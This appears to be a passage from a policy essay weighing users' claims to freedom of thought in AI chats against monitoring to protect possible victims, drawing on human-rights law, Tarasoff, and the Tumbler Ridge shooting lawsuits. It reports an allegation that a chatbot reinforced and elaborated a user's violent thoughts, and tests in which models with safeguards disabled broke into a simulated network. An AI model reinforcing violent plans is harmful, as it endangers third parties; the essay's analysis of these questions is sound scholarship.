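Some philosophers think lawmakers should use the concept of mental data anyway. White and Skorburg (2023), in *Why Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act Needs "Mental Data"*, wanted to add it to a Canadian bill that would have put stricter duties on AI systems that might do more harm. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. They give the example of a dieting app that logs when, where and with whom someone eats. Software can use such logs, which a regulator might see as harmless background information, to tell binges from ordinary meals, and a user may come to plan and restrain their eating through the app. White and Skorburg would then call the information mental data and put the app in the category with stricter duties.

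They anticipate the objection that the extended mind is too contentious for legislation, and answer with an example from animal welfare law. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what sentience is and which animals have it. But in 2021 Jonathan Birch and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the British government, set out the gaps in it, and concluded that ministers should regard octopuses, crabs and their relatives as sentient. The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act now covers these animals. It might still exclude them if the government had waited for philosophers to agree.

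White and Skorburg are right that a law can use a concept before philosophers have settled it, but their precedent supports a fairly modest kind of protection. The British Act created a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy. It did not give crabs an inviolable right. White and Skorburg themselves asked for closer regulation of certain products, not a ban on reading what users write. A mistake could also do more harm here. If Parliament is wrong about crabs, ministers will have taken some unnecessary care over them, whereas a provider that leaves a real plan of attack unread because it treats the plan as part of the user's mind may miss the chance to warn the intended victim.

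## The argument that thinking with an AI assistant is protected as free thought

A second argument for protecting the diarist's page is that some typing is itself thinking, so the absolute protection that human-rights law already gives to thinking should cover that typing. This argument does not depend on where his mind ends. Someone who rejects the extended mind thesis can still accept that he was thinking when he typed.

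This argument has the advantage of relying on a right that states have already accepted by treaty. Its weakness is the word "thinking", which may cover less in law than it does in an ordinary description of the man's evening.

### Article 18 and the inner sphere

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone "the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion". Its third paragraph lets states restrict the freedom to manifest a religion or belief, but does not mention thought. Any such restriction must be set out in law and be necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights. States may not suspend Article 18, even in a public emergency.

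Lawyers usually start from *General comment No. 22* (1993), in which the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interprets Article 18. The Committee reads the article as covering thought "on all matters", religious or not, and as allowing no limits on thought. It adds that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts, and bases this rule partly on Article 18's ban on coercion and partly on the right to privacy in Article 17. Because the right to privacy is qualified, the rule against forced disclosure may not be as absolute as the freedom to have the thought.

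The forum internum is the inner sphere of thought and belief, and the forum externum is the outer sphere of expression and conduct. On the conventional view, the diarist's anger belongs to the inner sphere until he types it and to the outer sphere afterwards. According to *The right to freedom of thought* (O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023), states may never limit unmanifested thought, but lawful limits can apply as soon as a person manifests it in speech or behaviour. Once he had typed his thoughts, the diarist could appeal only to privacy and freedom of expression, which are both qualified rights. Under the free-thought argument, some of what he types would still belong to the inner sphere.

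### Shaheed's four attributes

Ahmed Shaheed wrote the first substantial UN report on the right to freedom of thought while he was the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief. In *Freedom of thought*, Shaheed (2021) found that international law does not define "thought", that the drafting records do not explain it, and that courts have nearly always decided cases about freedom of thought under other rights. He proposed four attributes of the right.

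The first is freedom not to reveal one's thoughts. Nobody forced the diarist to type, so a reviewer who reads his page has not obviously compelled him to reveal anything. A court order for the page comes closer to compulsion, although the provider would have to obey it rather than the diarist.

The second attribute is freedom from punishment for one's thoughts, which in Shaheed's account include "fantasies and unexecuted intentions". Punishment can violate this attribute even if the punisher has misidentified the thought, and Shaheed says that private bodies as well as states may violate it. So if the page counts as thought, the diarist could object to a ban from the service as well as to a prosecution. Shaheed also worries about laws that punish people at a very early stage, such as those against opening online material that might be useful to a terrorist.

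The third is protection from impermissible alteration of thought, whether by coercion, direct interference with the brain or manipulation. People influence one another all the time, so Shaheed suggests judging each case by factors such as consent, concealment, imbalance of power and harm. This attribute concerns what the assistant tells the diarist. A provider that secretly tuned its assistant to turn him against his manager might violate it even if no employee saw the conversation.

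The fourth is a duty on states to create conditions in which people can think freely, for instance through education and access to information. Shaheed is unsure what the duty requires, and he cites a warning that governments could use it to justify controlling what people read.

Shaheed is cautious about whether a diary counts as thought, the question that matters most to the diarist. Several people who advised him argued that diaries, notebooks and search histories may themselves be thought. He answers that absolute protection for forms of expression "raises complications", including in the justice system, and that the right to privacy already gives these things qualified protection. He also points to the American Convention on Human Rights, which protects thought and expression as a single right and apparently does not make it absolute. That example suggests that merging the two could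 lower the protection of thought to the level of expression.

### Thought as an activity

The human-rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR) takes a broader view of thinking. *Think Again* (2025), its policy brief on AI, warns that a purely inner picture of thought makes the right seem passive. The brief calls thought "an activity itself that should be allowed to proceed unhindered". People do this in interaction with other people, places and information, and their opinions are its provisional results. Shaheed quotes a similar observation from Canada's Supreme Court, that often "our thoughts become choate only through their expression", meaning that they take definite form only then. On this description, the diarist's whole exchange with the assistant looks like one continuous piece of thinking.

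The brief also quotes the human-rights lawyer Susie Alegre, who writes that freedom of thought gives people the chance "to think ugly thoughts and push them away" before acting on them. The diarist did almost exactly this, and it explains better than any theory of the mind why he would object to someone reading his diary.

ODIHR does not conclude that the diarist's page deserves absolute protection. It distinguishes thought from expression, leaves AI surveillance outside the brief's scope, and raises but does not answer the question of when qualified protection under the right to privacy would be enough. It concludes that "unexpressed thoughts must remain private", and the diarist has expressed his, if only to a machine. The fact that an interaction shapes someone's thinking also does not mean that nobody may ever see a record of it. The police may ask someone about a long talk with a friend,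 for example, even if the talk shaped the friend's thinking.

### McCarthy-Jones's case for protecting typed thought

Simon McCarthy-Jones, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, has argued for absolute protection in several works. In *The Autonomous Mind*, McCarthy-Jones (2019) takes the purpose of the right to be mental autonomy, the ability to control one's own mental functions. People do not choose the desires and impulses that arise in them. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he holds that they become autonomous by stepping back and asking whether an impulse fits their own values and goals. In his view, the law should above all protect this reflection, which the diarist carried out between writing his page and going to bed.

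McCarthy-Jones argues that the second step needs privacy because people who expect exposure feel pressure to conform, which changes what they think as well as what they say. He cites a 1956 experiment by Eriksen and Kuethe, who asked people to say whatever words came to mind in response to a list of 15 words, and gave them electric shocks after five of their answers. When the participants repeated the task without shocks, they gave the punished answers less often, and some did not realise that the shocks were the reason. This is decent evidence that punishment can change people's associations without their noticing. But an electric shock is very different from the possibility that a stranger will read a chat, so research on how people behave under surveillance is more relevant.

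In 2019, McCarthy-Jones finally extended the right beyond the head. He applied Clark and Chalmers's conditions to search engines, concluded that "Internet searches have become thought", and proposed absolute protection for searches and diaries. This argument depends on the extended mind thesis and has all its difficulties. His later writing also uses an idea that does not depend on the thesis. In *Your mind needs you!*, McCarthy-Jones (2025) borrows the philosopher Peter Carruthers's phrase that sometimes "the thinking is the writing". His example is Winston Smith in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who thinks by writing in a forbidden diary, and he says that some conversations with ChatGPT can "arguably" be thinking in the same way. If the law accepted this view of diaries, no court could ever open one. He accepts that people could not claim everything they do online as thought.

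The most recent statement of this argument is McCarthy-Jones's *The state can read your mind* (2026). He blames the law's neglect of thought on a picture of thinking as solitary and internal, which he associates with Rodin's statue *The Thinker*. He considers Socrates a better guide, because Socrates thought by asking and answering questions, and writes that "the expression can be the thinking." The publisher's introduction, which summarises his position, adds that when what people type is "genuinely exploratory and unfinished", the state should have no more power to read it than to look inside their heads.

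The example of Socrates fits an assistant better than a notebook, because an assistant replies. He is a slightly awkward example to use in arguing for secrecy, because he thought aloud in front of people who were free to repeat what he said. But Athens later executed him, which may support McCarthy-Jones's argument.

In *Who Controls Your Thoughts?*, a Nautilus interview about his book *Freethinking*, McCarthy-Jones says that he was excited to find that the right to freedom of thought was absolute, but then began to worry that it could "overrule other social interests". If a listener claims that a speaker is manipulating his thoughts, for example, the listener should always win, because his right is absolute and the speaker's right to free expression is qualified. O'Callaghan and colleagues, who include McCarthy-Jones, conclude that enforcing freedom of thought might therefore chill speech.

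In 2019 he also doubted whether mental privacy should be absolute. Judges grant warrants to search homes, and he thought it "not immediately obvious" that minds should be different. He imagined a judge authorising a "mental search" that ran an algorithm over all of a suspect's data. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the 2026 essay, unless limiting the protection to exploratory text is meant to limit its downsides.

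In the chapter *What is thought and what makes it free?*, McCarthy-Jones and the philosopher Joel Walmsley (2025) limit the protection differently. They would give absolute protection to diaries and searches only when people use them for self-government, and to "thoughtspeech", or thinking aloud with others, only when its purpose is to seek the truth. It is unclear whether an assistant is more like a notebook, which would fall under the first rule, or a companion, which would fall under the second. The diarist would have a stronger claim under the first, because he was trying to govern his temper, not to find out anything true, when he wrote the page about the manager.

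The UN and OSCE documents give McCarthy-Jones little independent support. Shaheed cites the 2019 article among his sources for the idea of thinking outside the head, and ODIHR thanks both men for helping with its brief.

### Intellectual privacy

The American legal scholar Neil Richards offers a way to protect the same activity without claiming that the text is thought. His concept of intellectual privacy, in the definition that McCarthy-Jones quotes, includes protection from surveillance or unwanted interference "when we are engaged in the process of generating ideas". This covers reading and drafting, because people generate ideas by doing both. It applies without anyone having to decide whether a search history is part of a mind or when a draft stops being a thought.

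McCarthy-Jones wants to make intellectual privacy a pillar of freedom of thought, which would presumably make it absolute. But intellectual privacy fits at least as well under the right to privacy, which O'Callaghan and colleagues say gives people intellectual "breathing space". The right to privacy is qualified, so the state could read the diarist's page only if a law allowed it and reading it was necessary and proportionate.

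A qualified right gives users weaker protection. McCarthy-Jones notes that European data-protection law has many exceptions, including one for national security, and a user who distrusts the state may expect such exceptions to grow. But a qualified right lets courts decide hard cases by weighing what is at stake on each side. Under an absolute right, the outcome depends entirely on what counts as thought, so courts that want to avoid a terrible result will be tempted to narrow the definition.

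### The exploratory test applied to three messages

Suppose an assistant receives three messages. A novelist pastes in a chapter where a solicitor poisons his business partner and asks whether the timing is plausible. The diarist writes his page about the manager. A third user writes that he will be waiting in the car park with a knife this Friday for his former boss, who leaves by the side door at a quarter past six on Fridays.

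If the novelist's chapter is in its tenth draft, it may fail the test because it is nearly finished, even though it is harmless. Freedom of expression would still protect it, but it seems odd that a writer should lose the strongest protection by revising her work.

The diarist's page passes because what he wrote over the next two hours made it a stage in his thinking. When he wrote it at ten o'clock, it was a description of violence against a real man, and even he might not have been able to say what would follow. A classifier that scores each message as he sends it has only that page and what came before it.

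The third message looks like an easy case because the man has apparently made up his mind. It would be harder if he added that he could not decide between the side door and the car, and asked the assistant to compare them. His plan would then be unfinished and he would be exploring it, so he would pass the test in the plain sense of its words, at the point when a warning would do the most good.

Defenders can improve the test by defining exploration as being undecided about whether to do something, rather than how to do it. This fits McCarthy-Jones's account of autonomy. The diarist was examining an impulse, whereas the third man has stopped examining his and is working out the details. But dangerous people often waver. A man who writes down a date and then writes that he may not go through with it is undecided about whether to act, and few people would want to prevent the police from learning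 of his message.

Another problem is that the exploratory test does not follow from Article 18, even though it makes the conclusion easier to accept. Article 18 protects settled convictions as fully as passing ideas, and Shaheed's list includes unexecuted intentions. If the third man had kept his plan in his head, nobody could lawfully have punished him for it, however definite it was. So if typed text were thought in the sense of Article 18, his message would be protected too.

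McCarthy-Jones distinguishes two reasons for giving thought absolute protection, and the test does not follow directly from either. The first is that unexpressed thoughts cannot directly harm anybody. This applies less well to a message to an assistant, because the assistant may reply with useful information. The second is that thought is so valuable that the law should not limit it even when it does cause harm, which would seem to cover the third man as well. A defender of the test could reply that reflection is the valuable part of thinking and that the third man has finished reflecting. The existing right has never depended on that view, though it is a reasonable one.

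### Sorting messages without reading them

Nobody could reliably tell the three messages apart without reading them, since they might arrive at the same hour and be about the same length. Asking users to mark their own exploratory conversations would not help, because the third man would mark his as exploratory too. Software could try to sort the messages, but it would have to process the words.

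This is a serious problem for an absolute rule against reading, because someone or something would have to break the rule to apply it. Defenders have several possible answers.

Defenders of this argument could presume that every private conversation with an assistant is thought until outside evidence, such as a purchase or a witness, suggests otherwise. People already treat one another's minds in roughly this way when they infer intentions from conduct. But a plan disclosed only to the assistant would go unnoticed. And if the police may read the conversation once they have such evidence, the right is qualified, much like Richards's intellectual privacy with a strict threshold.

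A judge could read disputed conversations in private and release only those that fail the test, as judges sometimes do when a party claims a document is privileged. This would keep the rest from the police and the public. But a judge is part of the state, and the 2026 claim is that the state should be unable to read such conversations.

A third answer is to apply the rule only to governments and leave providers free to monitor. The publisher's summary mentions only the state, although in 2019 McCarthy-Jones wanted protection from corporations too. A rule for governments alone would stop an officer from demanding the diarist's page, but a reviewer at the provider could still read it and send it to the police, unless the law also barred the police from accepting it.

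The most defensible answer is to make the protection absolute against punishment and only qualified against reading.

The second of Shaheed's attributes supports this, and it would still have force because applying it doesn't require anyone to sort messages before reading them. McCarthy-Jones suggests using freedom of thought to challenge section 3 of Britain's Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019, whose limits on internet searching led a UN expert on privacy to accuse the government of pushing towards "thought crime".

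Courts would then have to decide when thinking has turned into action, which they have found difficult. McCarthy-Jones recounts an American case, *Doe v. City of Lafayette*, about a convicted sex offender who drove to a park in Indiana, watched children while having sexual thoughts about them, and left without approaching anyone. An anonymous source, possibly from his support group, told officials, and the city banned him from all its parks. In 2003, a panel of three appeal judges held that the ban punished him for "pure thought". The following year, the same court reheard the case with eleven judges and upheld the ban, on the ground that the city had responded to his action in going to the park. If driving to a park can count as action, asking an assistant where the manager lives might too, even if the man asking was still making up his mind.

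## The case for monitoring to protect possible victims

The case for monitoring starts with the person who might be harmed. If the diarist's angry page about their manager had been a plan to do harm, the manager would have had more to lose than the diarist. Defenders of monitoring can accept that typing is sometimes thinking. They argue that a conversation with an assistant can also be a step towards hurting someone, and that the person at risk has a claim to protection.

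If nothing stops it, an AI assistant can tell a user which entrance his manager uses or improve the wording of a threat, and many assistants can now also send messages and write and run software. A company that sells paper notebooks doesn't see what its customers write or contribute to it, but an AI provider's software reads each message and writes the reply. Its classifiers may already have marked the conversation as dangerous. If the reply helps the user, the provider resembles a locksmith who teaches a customer to open a particular door after hearing that he plans to hurt the woman behind it, and few people would call that locksmith a bystander.

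The user at least accepted the provider's terms, even if he never read them, while the manager accepted nothing, gains nothing from the diary and cannot find out that it exists. The manager's lack of consent is not enough to justify monitoring, since people are allowed to drive without the consent of pedestrians. But it does mean that a user and a provider cannot decide by themselves how private a conversation should be when someone else would be harmed.

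The argument is weak where it relies on the provider's knowledge. A company that didn't scan conversations wouldn't know what they contained, so that knowledge can't be the reason it ought to scan them. Defenders need a further premise, that anyone who supplies something capable of helping people do serious harm must take reasonable care to notice when it does. This is persuasive for a chemical supplier who receives a strange order, but much less so for a telephone company, which carries murderers' calls without listening to them. A provider whose assistant explains how to get into a house is in the chemical supplier's position, while one whose assistant merely receives a user's angry writing is closer to the telephone company.

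### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* says that she had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees reviewed what she wrote.

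OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, later said the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. This was the usual outcome, since OpenAI says most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the authorities' account that on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, and then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public,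 and then passed it to the police.

Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reported that Canadian ministers had summoned the company and that the government had threatened to regulate chatbots if their makers could not show they had proper safeguards. O'Leary replied on 26 February in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, saying that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company had lowered its threshold by adopting the flexible criteria it repeated publicly in April. She also promised better detection of banned users who return.

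In the letter, O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI had begun to loosen its test before the shooting. If so, the company may for a time have had both the looser test and a record of a banned account that would have met it. She does not mention reviewing old bans.

The case often supports better decisions more than wider monitoring. In June, the software worked and people read the conversations, but OpenAI then chose not to make a referral and failed to notice that a banned user had returned. A critic could consistently want employees to read fewer conversations and OpenAI to report more of those they do read. People looking back also focus on the one account that belonged to a killer. Judging the June decision fairly would require knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming that month but belonged to people who never hurt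 anyone.

### Claims that no court has tested

The lawsuits began within a month, in March, when the parents of a critically wounded girl alleged that OpenAI knew of plans for a mass attack (The Associated Press, 2026). Seven more suits followed in a San Francisco federal court in April. Students, teachers and a principal filed 30 more on 2 September, and British Columbia filed its own on 21 September. Some claims concern OpenAI's silence, and others what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar.

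The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's leaders refused. The September complaints blame the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any role. British Columbia's lawyers wrote that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Weichel (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* that the province has not proved any of its allegations in court.

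NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a complaint alleging that OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model the shooter used, to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". OpenAI responds that the plaintiffs have quoted her conversations selectively. In its motion to dismiss the suits, described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI counts more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 recommendations to seek professional help.

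Both sides could be right, because a model can refuse 1,800 requests and still answer some that it should have refused. The figure helps OpenAI's position but also weakens it, because a user who provokes that many refusals has given the company a good reason to look at her account.

OpenAI adds that after a run of cautious replies she complained about the new model and said she would switch to another AI tool. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report on the motion. If that is accurate, OpenAI's safeguards may simply have sent her to another provider. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a judge ordered the release of the conversations in December, so outsiders may soon be able to check some of these claims.

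After the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had guided the shooter before the attack, Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, also asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code. According to L'Écho de Laval's *Tumbler Ridge* (2026), she wants a clearer way to hold people and companies responsible for what AI does, and expects this to change how AI companies behave. She had received no answer by 25 September.

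Her request concerns ChatGPT's replies, while the province's lawsuit focuses on the failure to call the police. This difference matters for the argument that a provider is a participant. If ChatGPT did guide the shooter, OpenAI's position is somewhat like the locksmith's. If it did not, OpenAI learned something alarming about a customer and failed to report it, and the law has usually been lenient towards people who do that.

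### The duty that courts placed on therapists

The main exception comes from a murder in California. According to the victim's parents, in August 1969 a patient named Prosenjit Poddar told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help have Poddar committed. Officers detained him, decided that he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered that nobody take further action and had Moore's notes destroyed. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

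Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the majority of the Supreme Court of California began with the traditional rule that people have no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those it endangers. The rule has an exception for anyone who has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, and the majority held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. A therapist must therefore take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim if the therapist determines, or should have determined by the standards of the profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

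The majority took confidentiality seriously. They accepted that patients often voice threats and seldom carry them out, and they told therapists not to reveal threats routinely. But they also wrote, in their best-known sentence, that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," and they thought some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save.

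Most US states followed. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 that require therapists to warn or protect possible victims, 17 that permit it and four that recognise no such duty. In California, a therapist now meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

It is less clear whether the duty saves lives. Justice William Clark predicted in dissent that it would cause a net increase in violence, because some dangerous patients would avoid treatment and others would hide what they were thinking. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested this prediction by comparing states that adopted such laws at different times and in different forms, and estimated that mandatory duties raised the homicide rate by 5%. The estimate held up in several checks, but it is surprisingly large for a rule that directly affects only therapists and their patients,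 and other changes in the same states might explain part of it. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that more warnings mean fewer deaths.

### Whether providers should have the same duty

OpenAI denies in its motion that it has the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist". It has made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

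Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues for a limited duty. A therapist who gives a warning has to break a professional promise of secrecy, while a provider owes its users much weaker confidentiality, so the duty would be less demanding for a provider. She also considers Tumbler Ridge fairly straightforward because classifiers had flagged the conversations and people had reviewed them. A negligence claim would also let courts avoid deciding whether an assistant is a defective "product". *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have usually treated software as a service, to which the strict rules on defective products may not apply.

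There is also some tension in OpenAI's own position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has compared talking to an AI tool with talking to a therapist and suggested that similar confidentiality might apply. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) reports that the law professor Ryan Calo replied that this would not necessarily hold when harm is pending. If OpenAI wants the confidentiality therapists have, it should expect people to ask it to accept the exception for pending harm too.

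The case against begins with a part of *Tarasoff* that favors OpenAI. The court ruled that the campus police had no duty to warn Tarasoff, even though officers had held Poddar in custody and knew about the threat, because they had no special relationship with him or with her. OpenAI's reviewers arguably resemble those officers more than they resemble Moore. They had read some of what Van Rootselaar wrote, but nobody had hired them to treat her.

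Lior raises further difficulties. Trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, and reviewers may be worse. Poddar's threat was against one identifiable woman, whereas many alarming conversations identify nobody to warn. A therapist also has a limited number of patients, while OpenAI claimed more than a billion users in a statement quoted by MobileSyrup. A rule that produces a handful of mistaken warnings in a therapist's career could produce a great many when applied by an AI provider.

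An unnamed woman is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT fuelled the delusions of a man who stalked her. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*, she alleges that OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025 after an automated flag and restored it after a human review, and that she sent the company a formal abuse notice that November. If her account is true, OpenAI knew who was at risk because she had told it, which would make her case much closer to Tarasoff's than the Tumbler Ridge suits are.

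A broad duty could also distort how providers behave. If they are liable for threats they should have noticed, they will want to read more conversations and report doubtful ones to protect themselves. Being liable only for what they know may instead lead them to avoid looking, though Lior thinks courts would probably reject deliberate ignorance as a defense now that the danger is well known.

Justice Stanley Mosk's separate opinion in *Tarasoff* suggests a sensible limit. He would have imposed a duty only on therapists who actually predict violence. He wrote that holding them liable for what they should have predicted would lead the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". Applied to providers, his rule would not require a company to search everyone's conversations, but it would require the company to act if its own reviewers concluded that a user was about to hurt someone. A reviewer who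 decided that the diarist was only venting would have no duty to report him. What OpenAI's investigators concluded in June 2025, which is disputed, would also become central to the Tumbler Ridge suits.

Even then, the plaintiffs would have to show that a referral would have made a difference. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and it is hard to know what the RCMP would have done with a report the previous summer. When Moore called the police about Poddar, they let Poddar go.

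### Proposals to make reporting compulsory

Legislators could settle the question without waiting for the courts. US law generally forbids providers to hand customers' communications to the government. It allows but does not require them to do so if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Van Dort writes that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by staying silent, and would have broken no law in the United States if the events had happened there.

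She proposes a duty to report serious threats, modelled on the one for child sexual abuse material. Providers must report any such material they find to a national clearing house, which passes the reports to the police. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for failing to report, but the law does not require them to search. Under her proposal, providers would send threats flagged by their algorithms to a similar tipline, and independent experts would decide which to forward. She notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms to tell the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety.

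The attraction is that someone without a commercial interest would make the decision. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and supports mandatory reporting, complained to Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems. In the dispute about Lehane's role, the public has had to rely on the company and on people suing it for an account of how it reached the decision.

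But threats are harder to identify than abuse images. An image of child sexual abuse is illegal whatever the sender meant by it, and software can match many such images against known files. A description of violence may be a plan, a short story or the diarist's page. If providers had to pass on whatever their algorithms flagged, his page could reach an outside body before any person had considered what he meant. Requiring a trained reviewer at the provider to find a serious threat first would keep most such pages out of the tipline, but it would also restore some of the company's discretion.

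Van Dort acknowledges that an unexpected police visit can turn dangerous. She also concedes that her proposal might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, in which it was unclear whether the threat was credible and imminent. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear and that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

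### How much harm assistants make possible

If someone is planning a shooting, her conversations may be worth monitoring even if the assistant gives her no help, because they can reveal her intentions. For other kinds of misuse, the case for monitoring depends more on what the assistant contributes.

For example, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished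 in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

These campaigns support the case for monitoring in a different way from Tumbler Ridge. A request to draft an article under a made-up name looks harmless on its own, so a model that judged each request separately would have little reason to refuse. The deception becomes visible when someone compares accounts and conversations. But there was no specific person to warn, and OpenAI could act by closing the accounts. It is also hard to tell how much ChatGPT added, since the operators combined it with older methods such as the front organisation.

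The evidence is much stronger for attacks on computer networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on a simulated network for practising attacks. The network imitated a company's systems. The institute had hardened it and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

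The test made the attack easier than it would usually be in practice. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured what the models could do for an attacker when nothing stopped them. The result is a good reason to have strong safeguards, but it does not show how far a provider could rely on refusals instead of monitoring. Monitoring is probably important, because a security professional and a criminal may ask for the same code, and a provider may need to see the rest of the work to tell them apart.

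The idea of the provider as a participant fits best when an AI agent can act on a user's instructions. A user who tells an agent to break into a hospital's network has done more than describe an attack, because the agent may carry it out. Even someone who thinks a diary should be completely off limits would find it very hard to defend that instruction as protected thought.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on beginners in biology, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. A randomised trial of people doing physical work is better evidence about practical help than a model's score on written questions, and this result counts against the assumption that an assistant can turn any determined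 amateur into a competent laboratory worker.

The trial could have missed a modest benefit because of its size, and it did not test what assistants can do for people who already have training. It also used models from mid-2025. In network attacks, a model that never succeeded was followed one generation later by models that succeeded every time, so a provider deciding how closely to watch biology conversations today would need a newer trial.

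## Whether a right over one's mind would rule out all monitoring

Even if the diarist's page about his manager is part of his mind, that does not settle whether a provider may scan it. Police with a warrant may search a home, so anyone who thinks that nobody may ever read the page has to explain why a mind is different. The usual explanation is the principle of ethical parity, which gives the page the same moral status as the brain.

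### What ethical parity claims

The philosopher Neil Levy proposed strong and weak versions of the principle in his 2007 book *Neuroethics*. The strong version holds that altering the props a person thinks with is ethically on a par with altering the brain, because the mind extends into the environment, as the extended mind thesis claims. The weak version leaves open where the mind ends. It holds that altering a prop is as bad as altering the brain only to the extent that the reasons against altering the brain also apply to altering the prop.

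Suppose someone changes an address in Otto's notebook. On the strong version, this is like rewriting one of Inga's memories, because the notebook is part of Otto's mind. On the weak version, one first has to ask why rewriting Inga's memory would be wrong. If it is wrong because it would deceive her and send her to the wrong street, then changing Otto's notebook is wrong for the same reason, whether or not the notebook is part of his mind.

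Levy mainly used parity to defend interventions in the brain. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, he argues that such interventions are not especially problematic just because they are internal. In a later talk, *Cognitive Enhancement*, he holds that only a change's effect on the person's thinking matters morally, not the means used to produce it. Parity therefore implies that the notebook and the brain deserve equal protection, but it does not settle how much. Palermos, for example, uses it to argue for more protection for devices.

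Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, objects that the strong version is missing a premise. Being part of Otto's mind would entitle the notebook to the same protection as his brain only if everything that contributes to a mind has equal moral value. Heinrichs doubts this. He asks whether taking Otto's notebook is as bad as destroying the part of his brain that lets him remember to use it, or whether covering up someone's written sums is as bad as disrupting the calculating part of their brain with a magnetic pulse. He concludes that parity is at best a rare exception. People already rank the parts of a body this way, since nobody thinks cutting a man's hair without asking is as bad as blinding him.

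DeMarco and Ford (2014), in *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle*, also reject the strong version and substantially modify the weak one. They point to two differences: people can replace external props, and consciousness is located inside the head. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) notes that Heinrichs's case also relies heavily on replaceability, and doubts that this is wise.

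The doubt seems right about monitoring. Replaceability matters when someone destroys or alters a thing, because a good copy can undo the damage, but it does not help when someone reads the thing. Even if the diarist had ten copies of his page, the reviewer would still know what it says. Levy's two versions are both about alterations, so anyone who applies them to reading has to work out which reasons still apply.

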